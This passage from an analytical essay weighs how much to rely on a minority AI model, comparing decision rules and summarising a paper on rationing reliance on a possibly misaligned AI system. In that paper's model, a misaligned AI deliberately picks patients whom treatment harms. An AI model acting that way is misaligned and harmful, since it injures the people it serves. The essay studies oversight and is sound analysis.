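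A society that minimises its loss in the *worst case* looks only at the last row, where both models are bad. It chooses Hedge, which has no upkeep, even if that outcome has a one-in-a-million chance. If that outcome were impossible, the society would choose fixed share. Minimising worst-case loss is a poor way to decide about a hedge, because the worst outcome is usually one in which the hedge fails too.

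*Minimax regret* compares each policy with the best one in the same row and picks the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. Fixed share loses at most 29 more than Hedge, while Hedge can lose 134 more than fixed share, so a society using this rule would choose fixed share until upkeep reached about 0.036 per round. With only these two policies, the rule amounts to assuming a 50% chance of a swap, which is more pessimistic about A than the evidence on model rankings supports. It is still the most reasonable of the three rules for a society that has no idea how likely a swap is.

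Testing B without using it beats fixed share in every row, so it ranks higher under all three rules. If the last row is impossible, it also has a lower expected loss than Hedge once the chance of a swap exceeds 8%. These figures assume steady losses, equal upkeep, and results that testers can score without anyone following B's advice. When these assumptions hold, it is hard to justify actually using a minority model. The case for using one is strongest where testers cannot see how B would have done, or where B's developer needs paying users to stay in business.

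### Spread evenly or placed by task

Fixed share gives B the same small share of every kind of decision. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) shows that someone who doubts an AI system's goals may do better to rely on it fully for some groups of cases and not at all for others.

In their model, a designer decides whether patients get a treatment that helps some and harms others. Treating a patient who benefits is worth 1, treating one who does not is worth −1, and no treatment is worth 0. The designer knows only the average success rate in each group of patients. An AI system can tell who would benefit, but it may be *aligned*, and choose the right patients, or *misaligned*, and deliberately choose the wrong ones. The designer sets how many in each group get treatment and limits how much the system can learn about them. A more cautious designer gives more weight to the worst case and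 less to the best.

Suppose a treatment helps four in nine patients in a group. If the system has full information and treats exactly that share of the group, the result is 4/9 at best and −4/9 at worst. A designer who gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 values this at −1/9 and would rather treat nobody. If the designer instead treats only a sixth of the group and limits the information so that the system can't identify any patients with less than a one in three chance of benefiting, the best case is 1/6, the worst is −1/18, and the weighted value is 1/36. The limit is deliberately one-sided, so the system can still identify patients who are certain to benefit but can't identify those who are certain not to.

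Partial reliance comes from differences between groups. In Fudenberg and Liang's example, the success rates are 4/9 for patients aged 18–39, 7/10 for those aged 40–75 and 1/10 for the oldest. As the designer becomes more cautious, they stop relying on the system for the oldest group first, then the middle group and finally the youngest. The further a group's success rate is from one half, the sooner this happens. Near one half, treating everyone or no one works badly, so good advice helps most.

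With fixed limits on information, the best and worst results for each group lie on a straight line between full distrust and full reliance, so a designer who maximises a weighted average of the two will nearly always choose one end. A designer who uses minimax regret, which minimises the largest possible regret, may choose a point in between. In the youngest group with full information, relying on an aligned system gains 4/9 and relying on a misaligned one loses 4/9, so this designer would rely on the system for half of the group. The case for all-or-nothing reliance within a group therefore depends on the decision rule. The paper also covers only a single choice, with no chance to learn from the results.

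It helps to give a minority model the tasks where the main model is weakest by comparison. In Amazon's tests, Ergo beat Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE by 2.9 percentage points, but trailed by 19.9 on Amazon's own coding tasks, 39.6 on its very long ones and 39.9 on a test of scientific computing. If a company's work were split equally among these four types, giving Ergo 5% of each would lower the overall success rate by 1.2 percentage points compared with using only Opus 5.5. If Ergo did the same amount of work but only on the DeepSWE type, the success rate would rise slightly.

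A cheaper model can also be worth keeping for easy cases. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, the small GPT-5-nano was right 74.8% of the time and Opus 4.8 was right 92.1% of the time. Questions went on to Opus when GPT-5-nano's repeated answers disagreed. On held-out test questions, this was 11.4 percentage points more accurate than sending the same number of questions to Opus at random. Many companies could use a minority model regularly in this way without accepting worse results, although it would keep only the questions on which its answers were most consistent.

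The drawback of placing weight by task is that if Ergo handles only one type of work, the company learns nothing about how it would do on the other three, where a shift may come. Testing can provide that information for tasks whose answers someone can check. For the rest, spreading a little use evenly across types is worth the added loss. An agency with a million decisions a month, divided equally among ten types, needs a minimum weight of 0.05% to get 50 results of each type every month. At a gap of 0.2, those decisions would add 0.0001 to its loss per round, one hundredth of the upkeep in the break-even calculation.
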